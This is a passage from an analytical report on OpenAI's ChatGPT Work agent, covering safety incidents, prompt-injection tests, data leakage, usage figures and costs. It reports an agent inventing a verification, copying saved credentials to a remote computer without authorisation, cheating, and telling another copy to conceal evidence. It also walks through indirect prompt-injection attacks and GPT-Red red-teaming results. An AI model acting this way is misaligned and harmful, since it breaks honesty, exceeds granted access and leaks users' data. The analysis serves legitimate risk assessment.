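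OpenAI's definition of severity 3 fits this case badly, because the user may have wanted the agent to edit the draft, and only the content of the edit was wrong. The case still meets the definition, since a researcher would not expect an invented verification and would strongly object to one. No permission setting would have helped, because an agent that is allowed to edit a draft can also write something false in it. Only checking the result can catch this kind of error, and in this case catching it took a direct challenge.

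In the third case, the hardest to judge, a job on a remote computer could not read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders on the local machine for saved login credentials, copied three credential files to the remote computer, and restarted the job. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running, but had not authorised it to look for credentials or move them.

The instruction arguably covered this, because keeping a job running includes fixing what stops it, and some engineers would have done the same. But copying credentials also changes what the remote computer can access, possibly long after the job has ended, and a security team might object even if the user was glad to see the job running again. Sol had access to the credentials and treated that as permission to use them. The judgment in this case depends mostly on what a "reasonable user" would expect, and reasonable users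 will sometimes disagree.

### Persistence and supervision

OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which OpenAI employees use a lot. Standing instructions to keep going can strengthen the effect. The system card also describes the model's tendency to read instructions too permissively and assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

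This explanation fits the first and third cases well. In both, Sol met an obstacle that a less persistent agent would have reported to the user. The same persistence presumably helps an agent work on a project for hours, so OpenAI can't simply train it away. The explanation fits the false verification less well, unless persistence in finishing the draft led the model to fill the gap with a false claim.

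OpenAI has also seen Sol cheat on tasks, as METR did in its own tests. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour (METR, 2026). Such behaviour makes it harder to distinguish severity 3 from severity 4, because a grader has to decide whether the concealment is part of a larger plan.

OpenAI advises users to supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks. Mowshowitz objects that users are supervising less and less, and that this is "the whole idea". He has a point, because the agent doesn't save users any time if they have to watch it throughout a three-hour job.

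The user could supervise the agent without watching it constantly by asking it to stop at a few points where a mistake would be serious, such as before it deletes or sends anything. It would also help to tell the agent in advance what to do when it gets stuck. In the first case, an instruction to stop if any of the named machines was missing might have saved the other three, although a model that reads its instructions loosely might not follow that one either.

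### From code to office work

OpenAI warns that its coding results indicate risk inside the company more than they directly measure safety for outside users. Its employees often run the model at the highest effort, on systems where an agent can do a lot of damage. An office worker who connects Gmail and Google Drive gives the agent a smaller set of defined operations, and the agent asks for approval before many of them. She is also less likely to have credentials for a company's servers saved on her laptop.

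But the behavior in the three cases has little to do with code. An agent that can't find the spreadsheet named in a request might update a similar one. If it can't open a shared folder, it might look for the same figures in a colleague's private notes, and if two sources disagree, it might report that it has reconciled them when it hasn't. ChatGPT Work ran on the same model and used Codex technology, and its longer jobs resemble a coding session more than a chat. The rise in severity 3 actions in coding is therefore stronger evidence about ChatGPT Work than the fall in false claims in chat, although neither rate applies to it directly.

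OpenAI has since published a series of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Fortune reported in October 2026 that most of them were from May or June. Those incidents came before the public release of ChatGPT Work, but the dates alone don't show whether any of the later ones involved it.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in office work than in programming. Programmers usually keep every earlier version of their code, so they can often reverse a bad change in minutes. Many office files have a version history too, but an email sent to the wrong client usually can't be taken back. It is therefore sensible to require manual approval before the agent sends an email, even for someone who lets it read and draft without asking.

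## Hostile instructions and confidential data

An agent can also do harm because an outsider told it to. Suppose the analyst asks ChatGPT Work to compare offers from three suppliers, and one supplier's document contains a line telling any AI assistant that reads it to email the competing offers to that supplier. She may never notice the line. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into material the agent reads so that the agent will do something the user did not ask for.

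A language model receives both instructions and data as text in its context window. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Simon Willison's explanation that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". Most other software keeps the two apart, so a payroll program won't double a salary because somebody typed "double this" into the comments field. OpenAI trains its models to rank the user's request above text returned by a tool, but a model can fail to apply that ranking.

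The agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. A call for bids may require offers to use a certain form and reach a certain address by Friday, and a user preparing a bid would want the agent to follow those instructions. The agent has to work out which instructions serve the user's request, and a skilled attacker will make malicious instructions look as if they do.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving an agent three things at once: private data, content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An email account alone supplies all three, because it holds confidential messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send replies. ChatGPT Work also has access to files, chats and web browsers. According to a summary on news.baeke.info (2026), safety was the biggest question Willison left open in his August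 guide to the product.

A hostile instruction can do more damage when the agent works in a browser where the user is already signed in. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI gave this warning about Atlas because that agent could send emails, open cloud files and start transactions as the user. Scheduled Tasks give attackers another way in. If a task runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, anyone who knows the address can trigger the agent with text they wrote.

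### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI first tested GPT-5.6 against known attacks. One test put hostile instructions into the results from connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail. Another used stronger versions of these attacks against web search and function calls (the requests a model makes to use its tools). A higher score means the model resisted more attacks.

| Known attacks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
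|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Search and function calls | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |

The second row is lower at least partly because the attacks were stronger, so the table doesn't show that searching the web is more dangerous than reading email. OpenAI has since dropped both tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says recent models score too high for the tests to be useful.

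A perfect score on known attacks is weak evidence of security, because a real attacker can write new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to them, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero.

OpenAI also trained its own attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that learned by playing against other models in simulated settings. Each setting specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack worked, and the defending models earned one when they resisted and still finished their original task, so they couldn't earn it by refusing to work. As they improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. By the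 end, it could successfully attack nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

On 3 August 2026, OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red to the GPT-5.6 system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results. About 0.05% of direct attacks on Sol succeeded. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

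In a direct attack, the user tries to override rules that rank above the user's own messages. Companies that put chatbots on their websites have to worry about this. In an indirect attack, the instruction arrives through a tool, like the one in the supplier's document. The analyst has no reason to attack her own agent, so only the indirect figure matters to her. For Sol, it is about 75 times the direct figure. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but indirect attacks are probably also harder to resist because an agent can't do its job without relying on the contents of emails and files.

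These averages can hide large differences between kinds of attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI says only that it works on Sol less than 10% of the time. The results don't show which of the three models is safest, because Luna did worst on search and function calls but best against GPT-Red's indirect attacks.

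Sol did far worse in a later test, described in OpenAI's Astra system card. The agent was given a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but it is a good reason not to treat 3.77% as a fixed property of the model.

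### From one attack to many

If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack independently has Sol's 3.77% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 54% over 20 attacks (1 − 0.9623²⁰) and 98% over 100. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* likewise warns that a sizable number would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

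Here n counts attacks, not emails. Someone whose agent reads 2,000 ordinary messages and a single hostile one faces the 3.77% risk once.

The attacks are also unlikely to be independent. An average of 3.77% could mean that every attack has the same small chance of success, or that attacks always succeed in about one situation in 27 and never in the rest. In the second case, trying 20 times in the same situation would leave the attacker's overall chance at 3.77%. The real pattern is probably somewhere between the two.

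SuperAlign reports Anthropic's tests of hostile instructions on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer by clicking and typing, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% of the time with 200 tries. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have passed 99% after 24. Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the rate for 200 tries to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 tries even without the added safeguards, so the environment mattered more than the safeguards did.

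GPT-Red is also a much better attacker than most people. On a copy of an earlier test with human attackers, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. This suggests that an ordinary supplier with a grudge would succeed less often than 3.77% of the time. However, Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so Sol may do worse against a method that GPT-Red never found.

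Attackers can also rehearse, because anyone with a ChatGPT account can practise on ChatGPT Work before sending a hostile document to somebody else. OpenAI had GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, then attack the real agent. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

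ChatGPT Work supplements the model's own resistance to hostile instructions with approvals and auto-review. If the agent tries to email the offers, the analyst may notice an unexpected recipient and refuse. These checks should make theft less likely than the model's score alone suggests, though the published percentages don't show by how much.

The newer GPT-6 Astra, from September, withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol. At Astra's rate, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of 20 independent attacks would succeed.

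Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, found a smaller improvement. It tested Sol and a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, using 1,810 attacks from its own collection. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. At GPT-Red's success rates, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed falls much more, from 44% for Sol to 3% for Astra. Astra's training relied on the GPT-Red method, which may explain the difference, so Gray Swan's figures are probably the better guide to how Astra would cope with an unfamiliar attacker.

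### Leaks without an attacker

Confidential information can also get out when everybody means well. For example, if ChatGPT Work updates a weekly agenda from Slack and can read a manager's private messages, it may find one about a colleague's planned dismissal, judge it relevant to next month's staffing, and add it to a document the whole team can open. The manager has let the agent read Slack and asked it to edit the agenda. He plans to check the result before the meeting, but the team can read it as soon as the agent saves it.

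A human assistant would probably have known to leave that out. A sensible rule would be for the agent to include only information that the file's readers could already see at its source. ChatGPT's permission settings don't include this rule, because they control reading and making changes separately. The manager could approximate it by limiting the task to the team's own channel and having the agent write a private draft. He would need even stricter limits for a public Site.

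OpenAI tested for accidents like this in realistic workplace apps, including email, messaging and project management. It made the tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table shows how often the agent disclosed data it shouldn't have, with and without OpenAI's confirmation policy.

| Unintended disclosure of data | Luna | Terra | Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
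|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 15.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| With the policy, as users get it | 8.5% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

The rates in everyday work should be lower, since OpenAI chose situations where mistakes were likely. The policy helped all three GPT-5.6 models but not Astra. This may be because a rule about asking first only works when the agent realises it is about to disclose something. If Astra already avoids the obvious cases, the remaining ones may be those it mistakes for routine edits.

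With the policy in place, Astra disclosed confidential data about half as often as Sol. It failed against GPT-Red's indirect attacks about one eighteenth as often as Sol did. A company that switches to a newer model mainly for its resistance to attacks shouldn't expect an equal improvement in how well it protects confidential data.

### What an organisation can restrict

Administrators of Enterprise and Edu accounts can choose which plugins their staff can use. Turning off a payroll plugin, for example, removes one way for the agent to reach salary data. But the remaining plugins still bring in text from strangers, and on the desktop the agent may be able to open the payroll system in a browser where the employee has signed in. An administrator who turns off a plugin to protect data therefore also needs to check browser access.

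Network limits control what the agent's cloud computer can connect to, and similar policies exist for the desktop. These limits can stop the agent from uploading the suppliers' offers to an unknown server, but not from emailing them through Gmail, which the company has allowed. Tight limits also make the agent less useful for research, since it can't compare suppliers whose websites it can't open.

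Administrators can restrict sensitive actions in connected apps so that the agent can't send the offers through Gmail, whether by mistake or because of a hostile instruction. Staff then have to send their own emails. The leak in the agenda would still happen, because the agent only edited a file that the team could already read.

The Compliance API gives the organisation a record of ChatGPT Work's conversations and actions. After a suspected leak, this record can help establish what the agent did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu Release Notes* say that chats locked with a PIN remain in the message logs, so employees can't keep a conversation out of the record by locking it. The logs hold confidential material too, so the organisation has to limit who can read them.

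The same concern applies to the activity that Computer History records. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business Release Notes*, a Business administrator must allow Computer History before any employee can opt in.

TechRepublic recommends checking every request to a tool against what the user is authorised to do, and requiring human approval for payments, data exports and changes to access. The authorisation check wouldn't stop the supplier, because the analyst is allowed to email those offers and the agent acts with her permissions. Human approval could stop him if she checks the recipient's address before approving the email.

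In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had used HTML pop-ups to get around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and reach a user's entire chat history, a flaw OpenAI has since patched. Two months earlier, Fadilpašić (2026), in *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, described a hidden channel between accounts, though the findings came with caveats. Both reports concern ChatGPT generally, but ChatGPT Work users who have connected a mailbox have reason to take them seriously.

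A hostile instruction can also do damage without triggering any of these controls. If the supplier's line is an instruction to describe his offer as the cheapest, the agent can follow it without sending anything out or taking a restricted action. The log would show an ordinary-looking comparison of three offers, and the analyst would have to check the prices herself to catch the false claim.

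## Who uses ChatGPT Work and what it costs

OpenAI publishes a combined user count for ChatGPT Work and Codex, so people outside the company can't tell how many use ChatGPT Work. The latest count is over 35 million users a week, which OpenAI announced in late September 2026 at DevDay, its annual developer conference, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). ChatGPT as a whole had over 1.2 billion weekly users by then, so roughly one in 34 used at least one of the two agents.

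### What the user counts show

A weekly user is normally someone who used a product at least once in seven days, so an accountant who runs the agent all day and a student who tried it once each count as one user. The figure also doesn't show whether people come back, since a product would have five million weekly users even if five million new people tried it every week and never used it again.

| Date in 2026 | Products counted | Weekly users |
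|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | Codex | about 600,000 |
| Early March | Codex | 1.6 million |
| 2 June | Codex | over 5 million |
| 12 July | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 6 million |
| Mid-July | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 8 million |
| 16 July | Codex and ChatGPT Work | over 9 million |
| 21 July | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 10 million |
| 29 September | Codex and ChatGPT Work | over 35 million |

*OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives the earliest figure, and *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) gives the March one. All the numbers come from OpenAI. They count users, not paying seats, as *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (The Next Web, 2026) pointed out about the 10 million.

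The July milestones were particularly vague. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) criticized OpenAI for announcing them as "active users" without saying over what period or what counted as active. Other reports treat them as weekly figures, which fits the rest of the series.

Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 10 million users on 21 July, 5 million more than Codex had in June, but we can't tell from this how many people use ChatGPT Work. The increase could be higher than that number, because Codex got the GPT-5.6 models on the day ChatGPT Work came out, and some of the new users may have come to write software. It could also be lower, because existing Codex users who began using ChatGPT Work would not add to the joint total if OpenAI counts each person once.

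The new desktop app makes the count even harder to interpret, because it also gave existing Codex users ChatGPT Work, and the two agents can do many of the same tasks. A marketing manager who had been making her reports in Codex might have switched to Work in July and kept making the same kind of reports.

OpenAI also relaxed its usage limits during those weeks. This probably affected the amount of use more than the number of users, because anyone who reaches a limit already counts as a user that week. Sam Altman said on 14 July that use of the company's agents had grown 2.5-fold in a week, as 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. The number of users grew more slowly, from 5 million in early June to 8 million by mid-July. Looser limits would produce that pattern, but so would a better model that people wanted to use more.

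Agent users rose from about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in July to almost 3% ten weeks later, and programmers alone are unlikely to account for the additional 25 million people. By September, ChatGPT Work was also available on more devices and easier to find in the desktop app.

Even so, most people who pay for ChatGPT probably don't use an agent in a typical week. ChatGPT had over 100 million paying users at the start of December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Some of the 35 million agent users in September were on the free plan, and even if all of them had been paying, they would have been only about a third of that number.

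### OpenAI's study of Codex users

The most detailed evidence about who uses OpenAI's agents is from just before ChatGPT Work existed. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed Codex activity up to 11 June 2026 and compared OpenAI's staff with outside users on organisational plans (Business and Enterprise) and individual plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro). Automated classifiers sorted the requests, so the researchers didn't read people's messages.

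Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, reports that almost all of OpenAI's staff had taken up Codex. The share was 17.3% among organisational users and under 1% among individual users, counting only people who had used ChatGPT or Codex at least once in the previous 28 days. Individual users include non-subscribers, and most people with a personal account pay nothing, so the share among paying individuals was probably higher.

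The few who used Codex used it heavily. Codex produced 16.5% of the tokens that it and ChatGPT wrote for individual users, and 63.3% of those for organisational users. These shares imply that the average individual Codex user got at least 20 times as much text from Codex as the average individual got from ChatGPT. For organisations the ratio was about ten. Many of an agent's tokens go into programs and tool requests that nobody reads, so these ratios don't measure useful work.

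A few heavy users can make Codex look widely used in a profession. In companies for which OpenAI had good data on job titles, Codex generated 17.6% of the tokens that lawyers received. But when Johnston and colleagues calculated the share for each lawyer, the average was 1.9%, presumably because most of the lawyers had not used Codex.

Companies differ from one another in a similar way. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* defines "frontier firms" as the top 10% by AI use each month. These firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Some gap is inevitable because frontier firms are chosen for heavy use, but it has more than tripled. About 21% of active users at frontier firms used plugins in a given week, compared with 9% at typical firms. Plugins are important for office work, so many companies that have ChatGPT Work may be using only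 a small part of it.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) concludes that the habits of the company's own staff are likely to be "what the future of work looks like". But their conditions are unusual because they have no usage limits and know the models well, and in spring the company ran training sessions to get every department using Codex. In functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens rose from close to zero in January to about 20% in early April, then to about 75% within a month. An accounting firm with a tight budget and confidential client files would probably adopt agents more slowly.

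On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee using Codex had it working for 2.5 hours across all tasks. The heaviest 1% of these users averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. Outside the company, about two thirds of Codex users never ran two tasks at the same time during the week studied.

### Are people handing over bigger jobs?

Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long the requested work would have taken a person. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request for more than eight hours of work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The researchers describe the rise since the start of the year as nearly tenfold.

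GPT-5 mini, a language model, made the estimates by reading conversations from a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and judging how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need. The researchers tested it on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest people, so it could distinguish easy problems from hard ones fairly well. But results on short programming puzzles are weak evidence that it can recognise an eight-hour audit, and OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

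The measure also rises when people use Codex more often. If one request in 100 is that large, someone who makes two requests a month has a 2% chance of making at least one large request, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Those percentages nearly match the ones for December and May, so more frequent use could in principle explain the whole increase.

The data for smaller jobs count against this explanation. The share of users with at least one request worth over an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. If the only change had been from two requests a month to 30, the share should have risen to almost 100%. This simple model assumes all users are alike, but it suggests that the requests themselves got bigger.

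The study doesn't report how many of these requests Codex completed successfully. They came from less than 0.3% of all active individual users, because under 1% used Codex and a quarter of those made such requests.

OpenAI employed four of the six authors and paid the other two, from Columbia and Wharton, as contractors. Constantin objects that every figure comes from OpenAI, which sells the product. There is no obvious alternative, because only OpenAI has the logs. The authors published their classifier instructions and some unflattering results, including the share under 1%. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis, and OpenAI chose what to measure. A study of how often users threw away the result would have been at least as useful to a buyer.

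The data end four weeks before ChatGPT Work came out, so they are best treated as a baseline. According to OpenAI, about a million knowledge workers were using Codex each week in early June. The number of non-developers with individual accounts had grown 137-fold since August 2025, mostly because there were so few at the start. ChatGPT Work was meant for people like these, and the September total suggests that many more have joined since.

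Some of the use has little to do with a job. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a reporter had Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code fill out expense reports, book haircuts and report that packages had been stolen from her apartment lobby. Jessica Kriegel, a workplace culture expert quoted there, said agents reduce "the psychological cost of action". This helps people who put off tedious forms, but an estimate of hours saved won't include that benefit.

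### The first weeks

The "super app" the press had expected since spring confused many people. 字母榜 noted that OpenAI counted Codex and ChatGPT Work together while users still had to choose between them, and that people kept asking which one to open. OpenAI answered that Codex is mainly for programming and Work is for research, files and other knowledge work. That distinction helps someone writing a memo more than an analyst who wants a small program to clean up a spreadsheet, since either agent can write one. The new layout on 16 July did more to rearrange the buttons than to address this overlap.

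Demand also strained OpenAI's computers. Within 48 hours of the launch, traffic was about twice its previous peak. On 12 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, published a list of countermeasures, which 董 summarises. OpenAI had made the models run more efficiently, which gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity, and had reversed an experimental change to how much the models reason. Sottiaux also said that Codex's context window had been cut because the larger one had caused unexpected billing problems. Altman warned that the service might be unsteady for a while.

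At the same time, OpenAI encouraged people to use the agents more. When the joint count reached 6 million, it reset everyone's usage and suspended the five-hour limit, which normally caps how much Plus, Business and Pro subscribers can do in any five hours. At 7 million it gave users a reset they could save for later, and at 8 and 9 million it reset usage again. 字母榜 compared this to a continuous sales promotion for computing power.

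The promotion let people try long tasks that week without worrying about the limit, but it gave them a poor idea of how much usage they would normally get. In the headline of *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), published at the end of September, 爱范儿 praised the 25 new products from DevDay but complained that OpenAI had halved usage allowances.

### Which plans include it

At launch, the Free and Go plans included ChatGPT Work only in the desktop app, while using it on the web or a phone required Plus, at $20 a month, or a higher plan. Reports that call it free and those that give $20 a month as the minimum are therefore both partly right. Someone with a Mac or Windows computer can test whether the agent can handle a monthly report without paying.

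Paid plans differ mainly in how much use they include. ChatGPT Work and Codex draw on the same allowance, so a subscriber who programs with Codex has less left for making a presentation in ChatGPT Work. At DevDay, OpenAI also let people use their ChatGPT allowance in products from 16 partner companies, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). This is convenient, but subscribers also have to keep track of how much they use in those products.

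OpenAI reopened its $200 Pro plan at the same event and added a $500 plan with 25 times the usage of Plus. Plus costs $20, so the new plan gives no volume discount, but its buyers get a higher usage limit and a faster mode, Ultrafast. Because the limit is a multiple of the Plus allowance, it shrinks if OpenAI reduces that allowance.

Subscribers who use up their allowance can buy credits to continue. In company accounts, administrators can limit how many credits staff use. 虎嗅网 warned in June that agents use far more tokens than conversations do, and that this makes bills hard to predict.

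### What one job costs in tokens

An agent's token use grows faster than the number of steps it takes, because the model reads everything in its context window again at each step. If a job starts with c tokens of instructions and files, and each of its k steps adds a tokens, the model reads this many in total:

k × c + a × k × (k − 1) / 2

Suppose the analyst's budget job starts with 20,000 tokens of context and takes 60 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. The context grows to 140,000 tokens, but the model rereads it at each step, so it reads about 4.7 million tokens in total and writes 60,000.

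The prices in this example are invented. Suppose Sol costs $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. AI companies usually charge less for text the model processed at an earlier step, and the example prices that text at a tenth of the normal reading rate.

| Part of the job | Tokens | Cost at the invented prices |
|---|---|---|
| New text read | 138,000 | $0.69 |
| Earlier text read again | 4,602,000 | $2.30 |
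| Text written | 60,000 | $1.80 |
| Total | 4,800,000 | $4.79 |

Without the discount for repeated text, the job would cost $25.50. Luna's price is a fifth of Sol's, so the job would cost just under a dollar with Luna if it needed the same number of steps. With Sol in ultra mode, which uses roughly four times as many tokens, it would cost about $19.

If the job took 120 steps instead of 60, it would cost about $13.10, or 2.7 times as much, because the later steps process a much longer context. Compaction limits this growth, and a smaller context window triggers it sooner, which lowers the cost of long jobs but loses more of the earlier detail. This may be how the larger window led to the billing problems Sottiaux mentioned.

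For a job like this, the analyst's time costs much more than the tokens. If an hour of her work costs the company $50, the 80 minutes she spends briefing the agent and checking its files cost $67. Switching to Luna would save four dollars, but five extra minutes of checking would cancel that saving. So a more expensive model is often worth the price if it leaves fewer errors for her to find.

Token costs matter more when small tasks run often. Suppose a Scheduled Task starts whenever an email arrives, and each run begins with the same 20,000 tokens but takes only five steps. Each run would cost about 34 cents. At 40 emails a day for 22 working days, that adds up to almost $300 a month, even though many of the emails may need no action. Processing all 40 emails in one run each evening would probably cost far less.

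Users can also pay six times the normal price for Ultrafast, which runs GPT-6 Astra up to eight times as fast, at about 300 tokens per second. At that speed, writing the 60,000 tokens in the budget job would take a little over three minutes instead of 27. That could be worth paying for if the analyst is waiting for the slides before a meeting, but not if the task runs overnight.

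## The place of ChatGPT Work among long-running agents

A task that runs overnight still has to start somehow. What starts it is a better guide to an agent's independence than how long it runs, because whoever starts a job also decides that it is worth doing. By this test there are three degrees of independence:

- An on-request agent starts when a user gives it a job.
- A scheduled agent starts at a set time, or when an event that the user has specified occurs.
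- An always-on agent looks through the user's messages, files and accounts for things that need doing, and starts on them without a specific instruction.

The budget job could involve any of these. The analyst could ask for the variance report in July, or write the instructions once and have the agent follow them every month. An always-on agent might notice that the accounting export has arrived and that the finance director has a meeting on Friday, and offer to make the report before anyone mentions it.

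An on-request agent can do the job badly. A scheduled agent can also follow outdated instructions, and an always-on agent can choose the wrong job.

ChatGPT Work belongs to the first two groups. At launch, OpenAI said its Scheduled Tasks could "run once, repeat on a schedule or trigger, or monitor for changes". According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, to have an event start a task, a user describes the event and the action, then reviews three fields called Trigger, Condition and Prompt. For a Gmail task, the trigger might be a new message, the condition a particular supplier's address, and the prompt an instruction to add the invoice to a spreadsheet. The user decides what job should be done and leaves the agent to work out how to do it.

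### Cases near the borders

OpenAI gives "Let me know when my package is delivered" as an example of a task. The user doesn't know when the package will arrive, so the agent has to keep checking and judge whether it has been delivered. This is still a scheduled task, because the user chose what to watch for.

A broader prompt is harder to classify. Suppose a manager has ChatGPT Work run every morning at eight with the instruction to go through his email and deal with anything urgent. The task starts on a schedule, but the agent chooses what to work on, so in practice it is close to an always-on agent. A company that forbids always-on agents but allows prompts like this one still permits most of what it meant to prevent.

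ChatGPT Pulse, an earlier OpenAI feature, chose its own topics but only made suggestions. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, it detected that the user was stretching school holidays into long weekends and suggested timing the plans to the release of train tickets. OpenAI warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already completed. OpenAI later merged Pulse into scheduled tasks and said in a statement published by SQ Magazine that such features work best when they are "personalised, action-oriented, and steerable by the user".

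Pulse could choose a subject but had almost no power to act on it. A company can therefore give an agent more freedom to find work without giving it more freedom to act without approval, or the reverse.

Asking for approval also gets harder when nobody is waiting for the result. If one of xAI's Bots asks for approval during a conversation, the request waits for an answer. If the work started without the user, the request expires after about ten minutes. This stops someone from approving a purchase in the evening at a price that was only valid in the morning, but anyone in an hour-long meeting will miss the request. A request from ChatGPT Work may wait until the user returns. OpenAI's *Working on your phone* describes Remote, a feature that lets people approve actions on their own computer while they are out.

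### Claude Cowork and Copilot Cowork

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026, about six months before ChatGPT Work. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, calls ChatGPT Work "a direct answer" to Cowork. Both products plan and carry out multi-step jobs for people who don't write code but could use a programming agent's abilities.

Both companies also sell to particular professions through plugins, which provide ready-made sets of instructions. Anthropic's covered legal work, sales, marketing and data analysis. OpenAI released its first six for Codex in June. They also covered sales and data analysis, but the rest were for investment bankers, stock investors, designers and creative teams, with none for legal work.

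Geo News' *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that Anthropic's plugins set off a sharp fall in shares of American and European software and professional services companies. The fall reflects investors' fears and is weak evidence of what the plugins could do.

OpenAI competed on price and availability. Ty Geri, the product manager for ChatGPT Work, told Reuters that GPT-5.6 was "competitive with models that are far, far more expensive". Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, said Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, could do a task about as well as the largest at a fifth of the cost. Luna's score on Agents' Last Exam supports this, but its results at operating a computer are much weaker, so the saving depends on the task.

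Microsoft unveiled Copilot Cowork shortly after Anthropic's launch, although it is an investor in OpenAI. Microsoft has an advantage with companies that already keep their work in its Office programs. OpenAI has add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint, and added one for Word in September, but according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, each customer's Microsoft 365 administrator must allow the Word add-in before staff can use it.

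### What changed between July and December

On 10 September, OpenAI added a Data plugin to ChatGPT Work and Codex. A user can ask a business question, have the agent investigate a change in the figures, and get an interactive dashboard or report. The plugin also accepts a team's own definitions of its measures. Two departments can report different spending for June if one counts an invoice when it arrives and the other when the company pays it. Without being told which rule applies, an agent may add the two figures together. The plugins that connect individual data sources may still need separate setup.

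The models changed faster than the features. OpenAI's product page now describes ChatGPT Work as powered by GPT-6 and presents Astra as a new tier for work that needs "deeper judgment". GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 29 September, first for Pro users, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. By December OpenAI was directing users to the GPT-6.2 models. A company that tested the agent on its monthly report in July would have had to test it again at least once by winter to know how well it still performed. Enterprise administrators had some control over the timing, because GPT-6.1 Sol stayed off until they enabled it.

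Also on 29 September, OpenAI gave Enterprise customers team tasks, which are recurring jobs that several colleagues maintain together. For example, a team task might post a weekly project update to Slack. If the project changes while the person who wrote the instructions is on holiday, a colleague can correct them.

Team tasks also make it easier to disclose information by accident. One connected account can serve the whole team, and that account determines what the task can read. If it belongs to someone with wide access, the weekly update could include figures that some of its readers aren't allowed to see.

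### Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents

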